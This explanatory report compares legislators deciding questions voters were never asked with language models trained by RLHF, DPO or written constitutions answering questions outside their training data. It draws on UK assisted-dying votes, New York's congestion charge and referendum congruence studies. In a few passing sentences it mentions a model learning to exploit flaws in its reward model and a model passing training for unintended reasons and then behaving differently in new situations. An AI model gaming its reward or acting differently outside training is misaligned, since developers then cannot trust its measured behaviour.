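# Whether value-trained models represent people on questions nobody asked them

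## How do legislators and trained models come to answer questions nobody put to the public?

Elected legislators take positions on other people's behalf each time they vote, and many of those votes concern matters nobody raised in the campaign. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are now in a comparable position. Their developers shape their answers through value training, which means training on human preference judgments, examples of wanted behaviour, or a written statement of values. This material covers a limited set of questions, and users also ask questions outside that set. Political scientists have long measured how often legislators' votes match what constituents want. Machine-learning researchers have more recently begun to measure how the values in a model's training carry over to new questions.

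### Assisted dying, in Parliament and in a chatbot

In 2015 British MPs voted by 330 to 118 against letting terminally ill people get help to end their lives. The question came back after the July 2024 general election, although it had been "almost entirely absent" from the campaign (New Statesman, 2024). Labour left it out of its manifesto to avoid an awkward debate. The Conservatives promised to respect the will of parliament, and the Liberal Democrats promised a free vote, in which parties do not instruct their members. In a well-publicised phone call with the campaigner Esther Rantzen before he became prime minister, Keir Starmer had also pledged debating time and a free vote, according to The Independent. All of these promises were about procedure, so voters who cared about the substance had very little information to guide them.

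The Labour MP Kim Leadbeater then introduced a bill, which narrowly passed the House of Commons in June 2025. Labour MPs split 225 to 160, according to Labour Tracker's *Assisted Dying Bill*. MPs were still arguing over the bill in September 2026.

Now suppose that someone asks a chatbot whether the law should change, and that the model's preference data, the records of which of two or more answers a person preferred, contain nothing on the subject. (This is hypothetical because the big developers keep most of their preference data private.) The model still answers. It may back the bill, oppose it or set out both sides, depending on its training on other subjects.

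### How value training works

A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Demonstrations are of limited use for teaching values, because people find it hard to write the ideal answer to a delicate question and much easier to say which of two answers is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as a main reason for the next stage, which collects comparisons. Their running example is the question of who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The record holds the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not how strongly the annotator felt, a weakness that *Deep Reinforcement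 Learning* (2026) points out.

From many such records developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer to any question a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

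Suppose the assisted dying question had been in the data, with answer A in favour of the change and answer B against it, and the annotators had divided as the public did. King's College London's *Assisted dying* (2024), a survey of England and Wales, found that 63% wanted the current Parliament to legalise assisted dying, 20% did not, and 17% took no side or had no opinion. Those who took a side favoured legalisation by roughly three to one. The formula gives A a probability of 0.75 when its score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Scores of 1.10 and 0 would work, as would 6.10 and 5, because only the difference affects the probability. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

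A reward model can score an answer on a subject no annotator saw. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B, a small open model). The language model can compute those features for any text, but the weights come from the questions annotators did see. If annotators tended to favour answers that stressed personal choice in other medical matters, an answer supporting assisted dying may share enough features with those answers to score well, even though nobody decided that it should.

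Next, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more probable. On its own, this can teach the model to exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

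The strength of that penalty is an engineering setting, and depending on its value, the same comparisons can produce a model that mirrors a divided public or one that nearly always gives the majority's answer. Suppose the gap is again 1.10 and the model starts out equally likely to give answer A or answer B. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds by e raised to the power of the gap divided by the penalty's strength. At a strength of 1, the odds become three to one, and the model gives answer A 75% of the time, just as the annotators did. At a strength of 0.25, the odds become 81 to one, and the model gives answer A about 99% of the time.

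Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. Under the penalty just described, each set of scores has one best policy, so DPO can work backwards from the model's probabilities to the gap between two answers' scores. At strength 1, for example, a model that has gone from even odds to three to one behaves as though it had a reward gap of 1.10. DPO puts this implied gap into the Bradley-Terry formula. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), this approach uses less memory and computation. As its title suggests, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the two methods as interchangeable only under certain conditions. RLHF can also train on new prompts that no annotator compared, because a reward model can score answers to them, whereas plain DPO learns only from the prompts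 in its comparisons. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the evidence on how well DPO generalises as preliminary.

The remaining method starts from a document. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long account of the values it wants them to have and the reasons for each. Claude uses this text to produce training material, including sample conversations, answers in line with the values, and rankings of possible answers. These rankings can serve the same purpose as comparisons made by human annotators. Anthropic explains its reasons because it wants models to apply broad principles to situations the document does not mention. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public framework of rules, defaults and worked examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training "can never fully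 cover the space of all possible behaviors". It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

In 2026 the leading developers mix these methods. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training aimed at the constitution's values and the use of crowd workers for "preference selection". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, but doesn't give the share of each. OpenAI trains toward its Model Spec, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports alignment work at every stage from choosing pre-training data to grading answers in reinforcement learning. DPO is common in research on open models. For example, Liu, Bhatia and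 colleagues use it to train four open models on one value at a time in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026).

### Some terms

Extrapolation means answering kinds of questions that the sample did not cover. A chatbot asked about assisted dying extrapolates if its preference data contain nothing similar.

A question is unasked if nobody had collected anyone's answer to it before the representative or the model had to take a position. Assisted dying was not an unasked question. The parties kept it out of the campaign, but King's College London published its survey in October 2024, weeks before MPs first voted on the bill. The bill's detailed clauses come closer to being unasked, since MPs also had to decide on safeguards for capacity, coercion and judicial oversight, and few members of the public can have had a view on all of those.

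A held-out question is one whose answers researchers keep out of a model's training so that they can check the model's predictions against them. Researchers could use the survey this way, but even if a model's training included no human comparisons on assisted dying, it may well have included newspaper reports of the polls.

Congruence and responsiveness describe how well representatives' positions fit the public's. A representative is congruent on a specific question when they agree with the majority of the people they represent. Representatives are responsive to the degree that their positions shift as opinion shifts, across places or over time, whether or not they match the majority. The Commons' decision to pass the bill was congruent with national opinion, although only a little over half of the MPs voting supported it, compared with about three quarters of the people who took a side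 in the survey. If MPs from more favourable constituencies were more likely to vote for it, they were also responsive, even if some individual MPs went against their local majority.

### Where the comparison holds

For both legislators and models, a choice made on a few issues settles positions on many others. Rentoul (2024), a political columnist, described how this worked for assisted dying. In 2015 the Conservatives, who tended to oppose it, had a small majority, and Labour MPs, who were more likely to support it, were outvoted. The 2024 election gave Labour a huge majority. Voters who had heard almost nothing about assisted dying had changed its prospects by choosing a party on other grounds. Free votes are supposed to cut across party lines, and the political scientist Philip Cowley, in *Assisted Dying*, allows that this is partly true. Labour MPs were split, so predicting an MP's vote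 from their party still left considerable room for error.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) puts legislatures and value-trained models into one mathematical framework. In it, a large population has preferences on a large, possibly infinite, set of issues. A decision procedure sees only a finite sample of these preferences, each from one person on one issue, and must use it to produce a position on every issue. The procedure can also choose only certain combinations of positions. A legislature must choose among sets of laws that fit together, and a developer among the behaviours a model can learn. Qiu therefore treats representation as a problem of generalisation, the same problem statisticians face when they fit a rule to some cases and apply it to others.

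The comparison is inexact. Qiu assumes that issues enter the sample by chance, with important ones more likely to be included. Labour deliberately left out assisted dying, and parties have good reason to leave out other subjects that divide their supporters, so the questions missing from a campaign may be precisely those on which party is a poor guide. Preference data also have gaps, which depend on what annotators thought to ask and what developers chose to include. In an election, every adult who wants to can answer one very coarse question, while preference data come from a small group of paid workers answering a great many fine-grained ones. *Large Language Models* lists a narrow population of labellers among the limits of the best-known early RLHF work.

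### Where it breaks down

Legislators hold their seats for a term, during which they face letters, meetings, party colleagues and the prospect of the next election. They can also change their minds. *MPs would be right to vote against the assisted dying bill* (LabourList, 2026), written by a legislator, reports that Andy Burnham had supported assisted dying in principle but, as prime minister in 2026, opposed continuing the debate, citing the state of end-of-life care. The article also appeals to a duty to protect constituents, especially the most vulnerable. This is more the language of a trustee, who follows their own judgment of what is best for constituents, than of a delegate, who does what constituents would do themselves.

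No one elected the model. A user may persuade it to change its answer within a conversation, but this does not by itself alter the model that everyone else uses. Only the developer changes that model, and it does so often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production training as a continuing process in which developers update preference data, policies and reward models. OpenAI reports many changes to its Model Spec in response to public feedback, but the company still decides which objections to act on, and people who dislike the result cannot vote to change it.

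The House of Commons has 650 members who make up their minds individually, so some of their misjudgments of public opinion will cancel out. A single model serves millions of people, so a leaning it picked up by accident in training recurs across their conversations. But users can ignore a chatbot's answer, whereas they must obey an Act of Parliament. The stakes rise only as people start handing decisions over to the model.

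A trained model is much easier to examine than a legislator in one respect. Candidates for office can dodge a question, as the parties did in 2024, but a developer can put thousands of questions to a model before release and do so again for the next version. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering 225 points of the Model Spec. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counted as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to look for misaligned behaviour. Both exercises check a model against standards its developer wrote. To check it against the public in the same way, a tester would also need the public's answers.

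## What would it be to represent people who have no opinion yet?

To judge whether a representative got a position right, a researcher needs a standard to compare it with. On a question people have never considered, there are at least five possible standards: the answer they would give immediately, the answer they would give once they knew the relevant facts, the answer they would reach after deliberating with other people, the answer they would endorse after living with the decision, and whatever serves their interests, regardless of what they say.

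### One toll, five targets

New York's congestion charge, a toll on vehicles entering the busiest part of Manhattan, began in January 2025. Pollsters asked about it before and after it began, and engineers measured its effects, so it is a useful example here even though this report is about questions nobody asked. We can imagine a state legislator deciding in December 2024 whether to back it.

The immediate answer the legislator gets from polls depends heavily on the question. In a statewide Siena College poll that month, 29% of voters supported the charge and 51% opposed it (NY1, 2025). Partnership for New York City (2025), a business group in favour of the charge, commissioned a survey of 1,203 registered voters in early February. Statewide, 47% opposed the charge and 27% supported it, yet six in ten wanted it to continue, according to CBS News' *6 in 10 say they want NYC congestion pricing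 to continue*. If the opposition and continuation figures describe the same respondents, at least 7% of voters opposed the charge and also wanted to keep it.

In March, Streetsblog NYC (2025) reported a Quinnipiac poll in which 41% of city voters supported the charge and 54% opposed it. At about the same time, Siena asked whether it should stay or go, and city voters preferred to keep it by 42% to 35%. Support was almost identical in the two polls, but opposition differed by 19 points, perhaps partly because Siena also recorded people in the middle.

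It is harder to find out what people would think if they were informed. Even after a month of experience, voters did not agree on a basic fact. In the February survey, 41% thought commutes had become faster and 26% disagreed. Better information might have raised support, but it might also have hardened the opposition of a Long Island driver who worked out the yearly cost. Someone also has to choose which facts count as relevant.

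Deliberation also exposes people to one another's reasons. In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (2005), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge proposes letting citizens who dislike a decision petition for a randomly selected assembly to consider it. An assembly on the toll might have changed the question, for instance by asking for discounts or a say in how the money was spent. Its answer would also depend on who took part. New Jersey drivers pay the toll, but Siena polls only New York voters.

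People's opinions of a policy can change sharply after it takes effect. In Stockholm, about 40% of residents approved of a similar charge before it began and 70% did a few years later, according to Streetsblog NYC (2018). New York has not followed the same path so far. Siena's statewide polls favored eliminating the charge by 40% to 33% in March 2025, 41% to 39% in May, and 44% to 37% in the poll that Siena College (2025) released on 1 July. Later approval is also an awkward standard, because people get used to what they have. Stockholm's residents might have been just as content years later if the city had dropped the idea.

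Finally, representing people who have no opinion yet could mean representing their interests. NYU Tandon's *Has New York’s congestion pricing reduced congestion?* reports that about 80,000 fewer vehicles enter the zone each day, traffic moves faster and collisions have fallen. A pedestrian benefits from this even without having heard of the toll. A driver with no convenient train may pay more in tolls than the saved time is worth.

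A legislator who follows voters' immediate opinion votes against the charge, while one who expects opinion in New York to change as it did in Stockholm votes for it. A legislator who considers voters' interests has to decide how much in tolls a prevented collision is worth. In the suburbs, the first and fourth targets have so far led to the same vote, since voters there wanted the charge gone in March and still did in the July release.

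### Answers with no opinion behind them

The first target assumes that people have an immediate answer worth collecting. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that they often don't. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by coin toss.

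People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the more recent answers should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that the public was largely made up of one group with firm opinions and another whose answers varied at random. This account best fitted the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. On that question, fewer than one in five people belonged to the firm group.

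A little arithmetic shows how misleading such data can be. If a share *s* of people have firm opinions and everyone else tosses a fair coin, the share giving the same answer twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

Setting this to 13 in 20, or 0.65, gives an *s* of 0.30. A third interview would not remove all the coin-tossers, because a quarter of them would give three matching answers by luck. That quarter would make up 17.5% of the sample, against 30% with real opinions, so more than a third of those who gave three matching answers would have no opinion.

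To check whether vague questions were causing the unstable answers, Converse picked out people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much more stable, so the questions seem to have worked for people who had an opinion to report.

Psychologists have a less bleak account, in which people construct a preference from whatever considerations come to mind when someone asks for it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues review this work in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In one classic result, people choose A over B but rate B higher when they judge the two separately. In another, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

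Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for both problems in two datasets of human ratings used in AI research. In the first, PRISM, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, since a routine greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That looks more like a constructed preference, because the reply could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

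Among 44 exact repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages don't describe preference data in general, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also classified them partly by judging the content. In the wider set of near-identical pairs from PRISM, about 20% had scores that far apart, so most ratings were fairly consistent.

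The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives more reason to worry because its less consistent annotators tended to rate requests as less harmful. On a scale from 0 to 100, their scores were about 13 points lower on average. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not cancel out that difference. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether removing them also produces a better reward model.

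### Is there anything left to represent?

Suppose a voter has never thought about what part judges should play in assisted dying. One might argue that no vote on the issue can misrepresent her, because she has no opinion to contradict. On this argument, a legislator or a model can take any position on a question nobody has asked.

This works against the first target, because polling her would mostly measure the effect of the pollster's wording. But she may still have firm views on doctors, courts and how her mother died, and a representative can reason from those. Converse's respondents were far steadier in their party loyalties than in their policy opinions, and steadier than usual on policies that plainly affected a familiar group. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise accept that picking A over B in 75% of contexts shows a weak preference, which can be worth training on. However, while her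 views rule out some positions, they may support either vote, depending on how much weight each view gets.

Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book still frames the academic debate, gives a different answer. She argues that a representative need not act on people's actual wishes, but that those wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*). The legislator should act in the voter's interest, in a way the voter would not object to, and respond if the voter later forms a view. This explains how to represent someone who has no opinion yet, but it depends heavily on the voter's interests, and the encyclopedia's 2017 edition criticizes Pitkin for never adequately explaining how to identify them. Mansbridge's *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) also argues that legislators can represent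 interests that have not yet formed into positions.

Constructivists such as Michael Saward argue that representation can begin before people have opinions. In their view, would-be representatives offer people a picture of who they are and what they want, and people accept it or don't. A missing opinion is then the normal starting point. But a voter's later agreement becomes poor evidence that the representative was right, because the representative helped to produce it. This problem is worse for a chatbot, which can nudge millions of people in the same way.

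The voter without an opinion therefore has something to represent, though it may not be definite enough to single out one vote.

### Burke and the delegate

When voters do have opinions on a question, the old dispute is over whether a representative must follow those opinions, as a delegate does. Burke made the classic case against this in *Mr. Edmund Burke’s Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave on winning his seat in 1774. He told voters that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his hard work, and lets them down if he gives up that judgment to follow their opinion. He went on to act against Bristol's wishes on several issues. By 1780 he could not have won there, so he withdrew from the poll and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

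Delegates have no instructions on a question voters haven't been asked. They can abstain, go back and ask, or try to work out what voters would say. Working it out takes judgment, including about whether to aim for the answer voters would give immediately, once informed, or after deliberation. Trustees use their own judgment anyway, so the two roles are more alike here than on familiar questions. But a delegate is still predicting what voters would think and should give way if they turn out to disagree, while a trustee is working out what is good for them and may hold firm.

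According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Rehfeld argues that the delegate-trustee distinction combines three separate things: whose good representatives aim at, whose judgment they rely on, and how much the threat of punishment influences them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies the older distinction to models, where separating these three things helps. A chatbot might aim at exactly what its users want, as a delegate would, while relying on its own judgment and facing no election.

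### Voters who choose a gyroscope

Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, starts from how American legislators actually relate to their voters. In promissory representation, they make promises in a campaign and then keep or break them. In anticipatory representation, they do what they expect voters to reward at the next election. A legislator who backed the toll because of Stockholm would be anticipating in this sense, and would need opinion to turn before election day. In gyroscopic representation, legislators look within and act on their own principles, common sense and idea of people's interests. (Mansbridge also describes surrogate representation, in which legislators act for people outside their districts. New Jersey's drivers might hope for some.)

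In the gyroscopic case, voters change what the legislature does by electing someone already heading in the direction they want, rather than by trying to change what their representative does. In her 2005 article, Mansbridge compares this to betting on a horse that wants to run instead of relying on the whip. It works when representatives want, for their own reasons, much the same things as their voters, and when voters have good information about those reasons. Mansbridge distinguishes this kind of representative from Burke's trustee, who supposedly knows better than the people represented, because a gyroscopic representative may be popular for being just like them.

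A value-trained model comes closer to this than to the other two. It has made no promise about an unasked question, although a document like OpenAI's Model Spec works rather like a set of promises on the points it covers. It also has no election to anticipate. It answers from dispositions it already had before the question came up, and Anthropic's constitution is an attempt to supply dispositions that stay consistent on unfamiliar questions.

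Training is less like gyroscopic representation. Mansbridge contrasts selection with "induced" representation, in which voters use rewards and threats to make representatives do what they otherwise would not. Reinforcement learning looks similar to this, since it rewards a model until its answers change. But the rewards stop when training ends, and the deployed model then answers much as a gyroscopic legislator votes.

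*“Representation and Randomness,” Part One* (2010) quotes a related distinction from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In responsive representation, my holding a view is a reason to expect my deputy to share it, while in indicative representation, my deputy's holding a view is a reason to expect that I would agree. Anyone who uses a chatbot's answer as evidence of what the public would think is treating the chatbot as an indicative representative, which is reasonable only if its training has made it resemble the public in the ways that matter for the question.

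Mansbridge's own tests for gyroscopic representation are harder for a model to pass. She asks that public deliberation be good when voters choose a representative, and that voters be able to keep or remove that representative fairly easily. The public didn't choose any leading model this way, and a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor but can't remove the first model from other people's lives. Even the developer may lack good information about the model's reasons.

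### What would count as failure

| View | Failure on an unasked question | Could anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | The position differs from the one voters would have taken | Yes, by polling them later, if they have by then formed opinions that survive a change of wording |
| Trustee | The position harms voters' interests, or comes from careless or self-serving judgment | Often, where the harm is measurable, but people may disagree about which interests matter most |
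| Promissory | None, unless the position breaks a broader promise | Yes, from the campaign record |
| Anticipatory | Voters disapprove by the next election | In part, because one vote covers many issues at once |
| Gyroscopic | The representative departs from the values voters chose, or voters misread those values | Departures are visible where the values give a clear answer, but a misreading can stay hidden for years |

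Testers can look for gyroscopic failures, where a model departs from its stated values, by asking it many questions that those values clearly answer. OpenAI's checks against the Model Spec do roughly this. Such checks would not show whether the public wanted different values.

Researchers can observe a failure to match informed or deliberated opinion only if somebody briefs a sample of people or brings them together to talk. Later endorsement is harder to test, because people can endorse or regret only the decision they lived with. If New York had cancelled its toll in December 2024, the decision would have looked like faithful representation according to the polls, but pollsters could not later have asked New Yorkers what they thought of the toll after living with it.

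## How often do legislators vote as their constituents would?

To tell whether a legislator failed to represent voters on a question they hadn't been asked, a researcher needs the voters' later answer to the same question. Referendums sometimes provide it. Opinion polls seldom do, because pollsters usually ask about the general idea of a law, while legislators vote on its text.

### Matching a vote with a later referendum

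In 23 American states, citizens who object to a law the legislature has just passed can force a public vote on it by collecting signatures. In California, they have 90 days to collect signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. A majority vote against the law overturns it.

A researcher can compare each legislator's recorded (roll-call) vote on the law with the referendum result in that legislator's district. Both the legislator and the district's voters decided on the same text, and the legislator voted first, so had to guess what the district would think, as legislators do with most bills.

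Referendums count only the people who turn out, and few laws are put to one. Voters also answer after a campaign in which newspapers and interest groups take sides. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, counts this as an advantage, because early polls on ballot measures are poor predictors of the final vote. But a referendum therefore comes closer to measuring voters' informed answer than their immediate one, and a legislator who judged opinion correctly on the day of the roll call can still have voted against the eventual majority.

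### Two votes in three

John Matsusaka of the University of Southern California applied this method to 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 laws in ten states between 2000 and 2022. Some of the laws dealt with national issues, such as same-sex marriage and the minimum wage, and others with local ones, such as whether a North Dakota university could stop calling its teams the Fighting Sioux. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had voted at random.

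Voters upheld 18 of the laws and repealed 15. Legislators voted as their constituents did 79.6% of the time on the upheld laws and 48.8% of the time on the repealed ones. Matsusaka regards the upheld laws as closer to ordinary legislation. Because people challenge laws they think the legislature got wrong, he treats the overall rate of 66.3% as a probable lower bound for laws in general.

Part of the gap in congruence between upheld and repealed laws would appear even if legislators ignored opinion, because every law in the sample had passed. Suppose that 70% of legislators vote for each law regardless of their districts' views, and that 70% of districts support a law that voters uphold while 30% support one that they repeal. Congruence would then be 58% on upheld laws and 42% on repealed ones. The real gap is 31 points, about twice the 16 points in this example, but it does not measure only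 how well legislators read their voters.

The lower bound also applies to all legislation, including many routine laws that nobody would oppose. It is less informative about obscure laws that voters would have hated if they had heard of them. Such laws never enter the sample, because nobody collects signatures against a law they haven't noticed.

Congruence varied widely from one law to another. It was 23.2% for a 2015 South Dakota law on how candidates are nominated and 92.4% for a 2003 California law on health insurance. Voters repealed both. Congruence could be high for the repealed California law because researchers compare each legislator's vote with the result in that legislator's own district. Nearly all the legislators sided with their districts, even though the statewide total went against the law.

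### When a district departs from its usual politics

Matsusaka then looked for what distinguished the congruent votes. He used existing scores, built from legislators' records, to class each legislator as conservative or progressive. He also classed each law as conservative or progressive, in his main version by which party's legislators tended to vote for it. Legislators voted with their district 92.9% of the time when their ideology matched the district's vote on that law and 27.9% of the time when it didn't, so they followed their ideology in about 72% of the conflicts.

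This result could have come from a few legislators with fixed views who happened to represent districts that disagreed with them. To check, Matsusaka compared the same legislators across different laws, and agreement between ideology and district opinion still raised congruence by about 64 percentage points. A harder problem is that the ideology scores come from past votes, which party leaders or constituents may have influenced. Matsusaka gets the same findings when he uses party membership instead of the scores, so "ideology" here may partly mean party loyalty.

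District opinion affected how legislators voted, but their own ideology affected it more. Matsusaka estimates that a typical legislator whose ideology was against a law had a 20% chance of voting for it if 40% of the district supported it, and a 50% chance if 60% did. In an evenly divided district, an ideological opponent had a 35% chance of voting yes and an ideological supporter had an 86% chance.

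Mismatches were no more common when a legislator's general ideology differed from the district's. Matsusaka tested this by classing each district as conservative or progressive according to its vote in the previous presidential election. Legislators shared their district's ideology in 87.9% of cases, and the rate was just as high for votes that went against the district as for votes that went with it.

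Legislators were more likely to match their district when it followed its usual ideology. The district had done so in 77.5% of the cases where the legislator matched it, but in only 19.5% of the cases where the legislator did not. Matsusaka's example of a mismatch is a Republican district that favours a minimum wage but has a representative who takes the usual Republican position against it.

These congruence rates imply that legislators leaned the same way as their district on the law itself in only about six votes in ten, even though they shared its general ideology in almost nine cases in ten. Anyone who infers the answer to an unasked question from people's general leanings can therefore be wrong, and cannot tell from those leanings which questions are the exceptions. A model that has learned people's broad values from preference data could make the same mistake.

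### The Alaskan wolves

Wrong guesses by legislators trying to follow their districts don't seem to be the main cause of the mismatches, though other researchers have shown that legislators do misjudge opinion. If wrong guesses were the main cause, mismatches should be rare where opinion is lopsided and easy to read. But in districts where more than 70% of voters took the same side, legislators with the opposite ideology voted with the district only 24.1% of the time.

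Legislators can vote against their constituents' views even when those views are easy to find out. In 2000, Alaska's legislature passed a law allowing a form of aerial wolf hunting that Alaskans had banned in a public vote less than four years earlier. Each legislator could look up how their own district had voted. The law passed the state senate by 14 to 5 and the house by 27 to 11, but voters then rejected it in 29 of the 40 house districts. In the house, 53% of the legislators who voted on the law sided with the majority in their district, as did 47% in the senate.

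About 41% of house members' votes would have matched their districts' opinions by chance, so there was some connection between the two. But voters had been asked about wolf hunting about as directly as they can be asked about a law, and legislators still matched their opinions less often on it than on average. Asking people first helps only if their representative is willing to follow the answer.

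### Switzerland and the trouble with a single percentage

Switzerland is the other good place to do this research. Every constitutional amendment that parliament proposes goes to a public vote, and ordinary laws go to one if opponents collect 50,000 signatures. Citizens can also propose amendments through initiatives. Parliament votes on all of these before the public does, and the wording is identical.

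Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger (2011), in *Evaluating the Median Voter Model’s Explanatory Power*, studied the Swiss upper house, whose 46 members are mostly elected by majority vote in the cantons, the equivalent of states. They used video recordings to determine how each senator voted on 24 proposals between 2007 and 2010. Senators voted with the majority in their canton in 67.6% of 859 votes. The figure rose to 73.0% when the researchers left out results in which between 45% and 55% of a canton's voters voted yes.

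This looks much like Matsusaka's result. However, Stadelmann and colleagues also estimated how much a senator's vote depended on the canton's opinion. A senator was only 8.4 percentage points more likely to vote yes if the canton's majority would later do so. The study's published coefficients show how so small an effect can go with fairly high congruence. They imply these chances that a senator votes yes:

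| Kind of proposal | Canton later votes no | Canton later votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Law challenged by petition | 84% | 92% |
| Constitutional change proposed by parliament | 94% | 97% |
| Citizens' initiative | 15% | 29% |

Senators mostly voted for parliament's own proposals and against citizens' initiatives, whatever voters in their canton thought. A senator who always did this would agree with those voters whenever they did the same. Much of the 67.6% agreement may therefore reflect habits that senators and voters share, rather than senators responding to opinion on each proposal.

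The same researchers studied both houses together. An early version of the study, Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger (2011), covered 102 proposals and estimated the effect of district opinion at 16.8 percentage points. The journal article, *Quantifying parliamentary representation of constituents’ preferences with quasi-experimental data* (2013), covered 118 proposals and reports that legislators were "slightly" more likely to accept a proposal when their constituents did.

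Congruence has another weakness where several people represent the same place. Members of the Swiss lower house are elected by proportional representation. Stadelmann, Torrens and Portmann (2019), in *A Quasi-Natural Experiment on Electoral Rules and Political Representation*, found that their chance of voting yes was about one percentage point higher for each additional percentage point of yes votes in their canton. Senators' chance of voting yes rose steeply as support increased from about 35% to 65%, and changed much less outside that range.

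If 60% of a canton's voters favour a proposal and its ten lower-house members vote six to four for it, the delegation matches the voters' split exactly. Its congruence is still only 60%, because four members voted against the majority of voters.

The majority of a delegation can also match its voters more often than its individual members do. *Parliaments As Condorcet Juries*, by Stadelmann, Eichenberger and Portmann, applies Condorcet's jury theorem to legislators. If three members each match their voters two times in three, and their errors are unrelated, at least two of them will match 74% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, since members of the same party tend to make the same errors.

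### Why another American study found 79%

Giger, Klüver and Witko (2019), in *Electoral Vulnerability, Party Affiliation, and Dyadic Constituency Responsiveness in U.S. Legislatures*, used the same method as Matsusaka and got a higher figure. They matched 3,305 decisions by 818 legislators with 27 referendums in six states between 2011 and 2014. Legislators agreed with their districts 79.2% of the time.

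The choice of laws probably explains most of the difference. Only a handful of these referendums came from citizens trying to overturn a law, and legislatures had put most of the others on the ballot, often because the state constitution required it. The result is almost identical to Matsusaka's 79.6% for laws that voters upheld. So American state legislators plausibly vote as their constituents would about two-thirds of the time on laws that somebody fought to overturn and about four-fifths of the time on less contested ones, though the figures are much lower for some individual laws.

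Elections seem to add only a little pressure once legislators are in office. Giger and colleagues found that legislators who were running again were about 4 percentage points less likely to vote against their district. The margin of their last victory made no difference overall, although Democrats who had barely won were nearly 15 points less likely to do so than Republicans in the same position. In Matsusaka's data, congruence was 1 to 3 points lower among legislators barred by term limits from running again, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Matsusaka concludes that voters get representation mainly by choosing people who already share their ideology, as in Mansbridge's gyroscopic account, which would make representation depend heavily on how well voters choose.

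### Free votes in Britain

Britain rarely holds referendums, so researchers there have to estimate local opinion from surveys. But a national poll of 10,000 people contains fewer than 20 respondents per constituency. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2016), in *Dyadic Representation in a Westminster System*, addressed this problem with multilevel regression and post-stratification. They estimated how opinion varied with people's age, education and other characteristics, and with the kind of place they lived in. They then used the census to work out how many people of each type lived in each constituency.

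One especially useful vote they studied took place in February 2013, when MPs voted on a bill to allow same-sex couples to marry. No main party had put the bill in its manifesto for the 2010 election, and the parties gave their MPs a free vote. The bill passed this first major vote, with 395 of the 570 MPs who voted in favour. Its supporters included 218 of 240 Labour MPs and 44 of 48 Liberal Democrats, but only 126 of 266 Conservatives.

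Even within parties, MPs from more supportive constituencies were more likely to vote for the bill. A Conservative MP whose constituency was 63.5% in favour was about 10 percentage points more likely to support the bill than one whose constituency was at the average of 58.3%. For Labour MPs the difference was about 3 points, partly because almost all of them supported it.

Hanretty and colleagues measured responsiveness, but their figures also allow a rough estimate of congruence. If nearly every constituency had a majority in favour of same-sex marriage, about 69% of the MPs who voted did so in line with their constituency's majority, which is close to the American and Swiss averages.

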